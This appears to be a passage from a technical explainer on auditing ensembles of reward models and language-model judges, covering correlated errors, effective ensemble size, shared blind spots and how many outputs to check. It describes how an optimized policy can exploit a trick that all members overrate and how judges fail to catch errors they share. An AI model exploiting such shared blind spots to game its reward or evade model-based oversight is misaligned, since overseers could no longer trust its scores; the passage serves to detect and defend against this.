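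Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as anchors, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. On school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42. When at least one candidate answer was correct, the two models ranked a correct answer first 73 and 66 percent of the time. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so at least one model must have been a poor measure of quality there, but the scores don't show which. Afrin and Shihab recommend using anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

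### Why 80 pairs of answers proved nothing

A guarantee about shared error takes a lot of data even with good anchors, which is why Afrin and Shihab's guarantee for the mathematics problems was too loose to be useful. They used an exact check of the final answer as one anchor and a reward model as the other. For two answers to each of 80 problems, they measured the ensemble's error against each anchor, then subtracted one answer's error from the other's to cancel any constant offset for that problem. They estimated the error's variance by multiplying the differences from the two anchors and halving the average product.

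The median estimate was 0.017. To turn an estimate from 80 pairs into an upper limit that holds with 97.5 percent confidence, they had to add a margin. All scores lay between 0 and 1, so each difference could be anywhere from −2 to 2, and the margin was

$$2 \cdot 2 \cdot \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \cdot 80}} \approx 0.61.$$

The margin was about 36 times the estimate. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and search size, the resulting upper limit on the selected answer's error was at or above the largest error the scale allowed. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

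The margin is this wide because it allows for any distribution of errors within the range, including one with very rare, very large errors.

### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

A less ambitious measurement is the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two members. If all $M$ members have errors of equal variance, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

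independent members. This *effective number* equals $M$ when $\rho$ is 0 and falls to 1 when $\rho$ is 1. As $M$ grows, it approaches $1/\rho$.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95 percent interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five of them were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more models with the same correlation would keep the total below 2.6, however many were added.

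The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 percent. On a second set of sentence pairs, the vote was right on 77.7 percent and the best model on 84.2 percent.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Because there were three possible labels, the models could all be wrong and still disagree, and on 22 of the 51 items they split between the two wrong labels. A check for disagreement would have flagged those 22. It would have missed the other 29, which were blind spots in the strict sense because all nine models gave the same wrong label. The models agreed on 319 items in total and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent.

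Some of the apparent shared error reflects doubtful labels in Kohli's answer key. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset where the human annotators disagreed most, and on 22 items, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the key's label. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, for which the dataset supplies fixed answers.

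Choosing models from different families didn't help much. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the average of 2.09 for sets of seven chosen from all nine. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

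*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable. If an event with a true probability of 70 percent happens, every forecaster who gave the right probability is off by 30 points in the same direction. But this also affects human forecasters, and the correlation between their errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

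### Why average correlation can miss joint failures

The effective number describes the accuracy of an average. A cautious rule such as the minimum depends more on the *all-wrong rate*, the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. Pairwise correlations do not determine this rate in an ensemble of three or more members.

Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with an example of three members that are each wrong half the time. For two ensembles, the table divides the inputs into four equal groups and lists which members are wrong in each group.

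| Group of inputs | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both ensembles, any two members are wrong together on 25 percent of the inputs, as often as if their errors were independent, so the correlation is 0 and the effective number is 3. But the number of errors on each input is always even in ensemble A and always odd in B, so the all-wrong rate is 0 in A and 25 percent in B.

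Suppose the task has only two labels. The members of each ensemble then agree only on the first group of inputs, where they are all right in A and all wrong in B. A majority vote would make B look better, because it is wrong on 75 percent of inputs in A and only 25 percent in B. A developer who compared the ensembles by correlation, rate of agreement or majority accuracy would have no reason to prefer A, although it is the only one in which at least one member is right on every input.

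In a more realistic case, all members fail on the same 5 percent of inputs, and each fails independently on 20 percent of the rest. The correlation between two members is only 0.17. Going from 9 members to 100 raises the effective number of members from 3.9 to 5.7, but all members still fail together on 5 percent of inputs.

Chen looked for this pattern in 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, an all-wrong rate of 5.2 percent. Chen then fitted a standard statistical model in which each problem has a hidden difficulty that affects every language model's chance of failing. When matched to how often pairs of language models failed together, the statistical model predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1 percent. A more detailed version that matched every pair separately predicted 2.3 percent.

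All the models were wrong on only 17 problems, so the all-wrong rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the simpler prediction, with a 90 percent interval of 1.7 to 3.4. When Chen drew smaller groups of models at random, the ratio rose steadily from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the full set, so pairwise figures become more misleading as an ensemble grows. In a test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed on 5 of them, again more often than the fitted model predicted.

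These rates don't show what AI systems are unable to do, because Chen left out the versions of models that reason at length before answering, and a mistake in the answer key or the grading would also count as a failure by every model. But a system that always returns one of these models' answers can't be right on more than 94.8 percent of the mathematics problems, whatever rule it uses to choose.

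The format of a test can also hide shared ignorance. On 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions in their own words, all 18 failed on 10 of them. Part of this change comes from using fewer models. The count also depends on grading by a panel of language models, and it fell from 10 to 3 under the most lenient grading. But guessing must also play a part, because if 52 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right even if none knows the answer. Comparisons between two responses are even easier to guess, so a low all-wrong rate on them is weak evidence that some member understands the difference.

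### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain tend to be more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

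On the first set, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the second set, higher accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared company added 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. Choosing models with different origins therefore reduces shared errors, but doesn't cancel the effect of accuracy.

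Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on questions with $k$ options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will agree at the rate

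$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}.$$

Similarity is the agreement beyond this rate, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models give the same answer to 90 percent of four-option questions. Then $\kappa$ is 0.85 if each model is 50 percent accurate, but only 0.46 if each is 90 percent accurate. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Even after correcting for accuracy, more capable models were more similar to each other.

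A less worrying explanation is that, as models improve, a larger share of their remaining apparent errors may be on questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer key, where good models would naturally agree. Neither result rules this out, and the models in both studies are now old. Kohli and Chen tested newer models and still found many joint failures.

Similar mistakes also make a strong model less useful for judging other models. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although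 the Llama model was 10 points more accurate. Ensemble experiments that measured quality with a larger reward model may have missed some shared error for the same reason.

### Planting a known error

A developer can begin an audit with an error whose cause is known. Suppose an ensemble will judge answers to science questions. From the training data, the developer copies only the comparisons in which the better answer cites a paper and the worse one doesn't, so citations predict every label in the copy. The developer trains an ensemble on this copy in the same way as the real one, then tests it on pairs in which only the wrong answer has a citation.

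For each test pair, the developer counts the members that prefer the wrong answer. The training method can produce useful disagreement about this kind of feature if at least one member prefers the right answer on nearly every pair, but it leaves a large blind spot if all the members prefer the wrong answer on 30 percent of pairs. To find out how many of these pairs are simply hard, the developer trains a second ensemble on the same number of ordinary comparisons. The image datasets that join a digit to a vehicle are also planted tests, and they clearly exposed the weakness of ordinary training.

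Passing the test gives little evidence about features that are easier or harder to learn than the planted one, so a developer should plant several features, from a fixed phrase to a style of argument. Retraining may not be practical for reward models downloaded from other organizations. The developer can instead edit the test answers, as Fein and colleagues did when they added expressions of doubt to correct answers.

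### Checking what the optimizer selects

Planted errors test the training method, but the real ensemble may have blind spots that nobody thought to plant. To find those, the developer has to check real outputs against an anchor. Tasks with verifiable answers are the best place to start, because running a program or checking a number doesn't depend on the tastes that annotators and reward models may share. The tasks should be moderately difficult. Afrin and Shihab also tried programming problems, but the small model that wrote the answers passed none of the tests, so the anchor couldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

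The outputs should come from the optimized policy, or from best-of-K selection with as many candidates as the real system will use. The trick described earlier appears in one response in a thousand and makes every member overrate that response by 10 points. A developer who checks random responses from the starting policy needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With 1,024 candidates per prompt, a response containing the trick wins on 64 percent of prompts, so checking the winners for three prompts gives about the same chance.

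The developer should randomly sample both the high-scoring outputs on which the members agree and the disputed ones. The disputed outputs show whether the penalty is rejecting good responses. Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting disagreement against error for every checked output, so that outputs with low disagreement and large error stand out.

Researchers should read each question that every model misses before counting it as a shared blind spot. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all 15 models missed the same five of the 305 multiple-choice questions. Only two of these were clearly the models' own mistakes. The right answer to each was "both" or "none of the above", and models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Of the other three questions, one depended on a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars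 disagree.

### How many outputs to check

If a fraction $p$ of outputs contain a certain error, the probability that $n$ random checks all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For this to be at most 5 percent,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Share of outputs with the error | Checks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
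| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if 300 random checks find no error, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. At that rate, a system that answers a million questions could still give about 10,000 bad answers. If a single bad output could do serious harm, no practical number of random checks is enough.

The checks must also be independent. Three hundred responses to one prompt may all contain the same mistake, so the developer should sample many prompts and take one output from each. If a reviewer notices only half the errors, the audit needs twice as many checks, but no number of checks is enough if the reviewer shares the members' bias.

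An audit also goes out of date once the developer retrains the members on the failures it found, so the next audit needs new prompts and outputs from the retrained policy.
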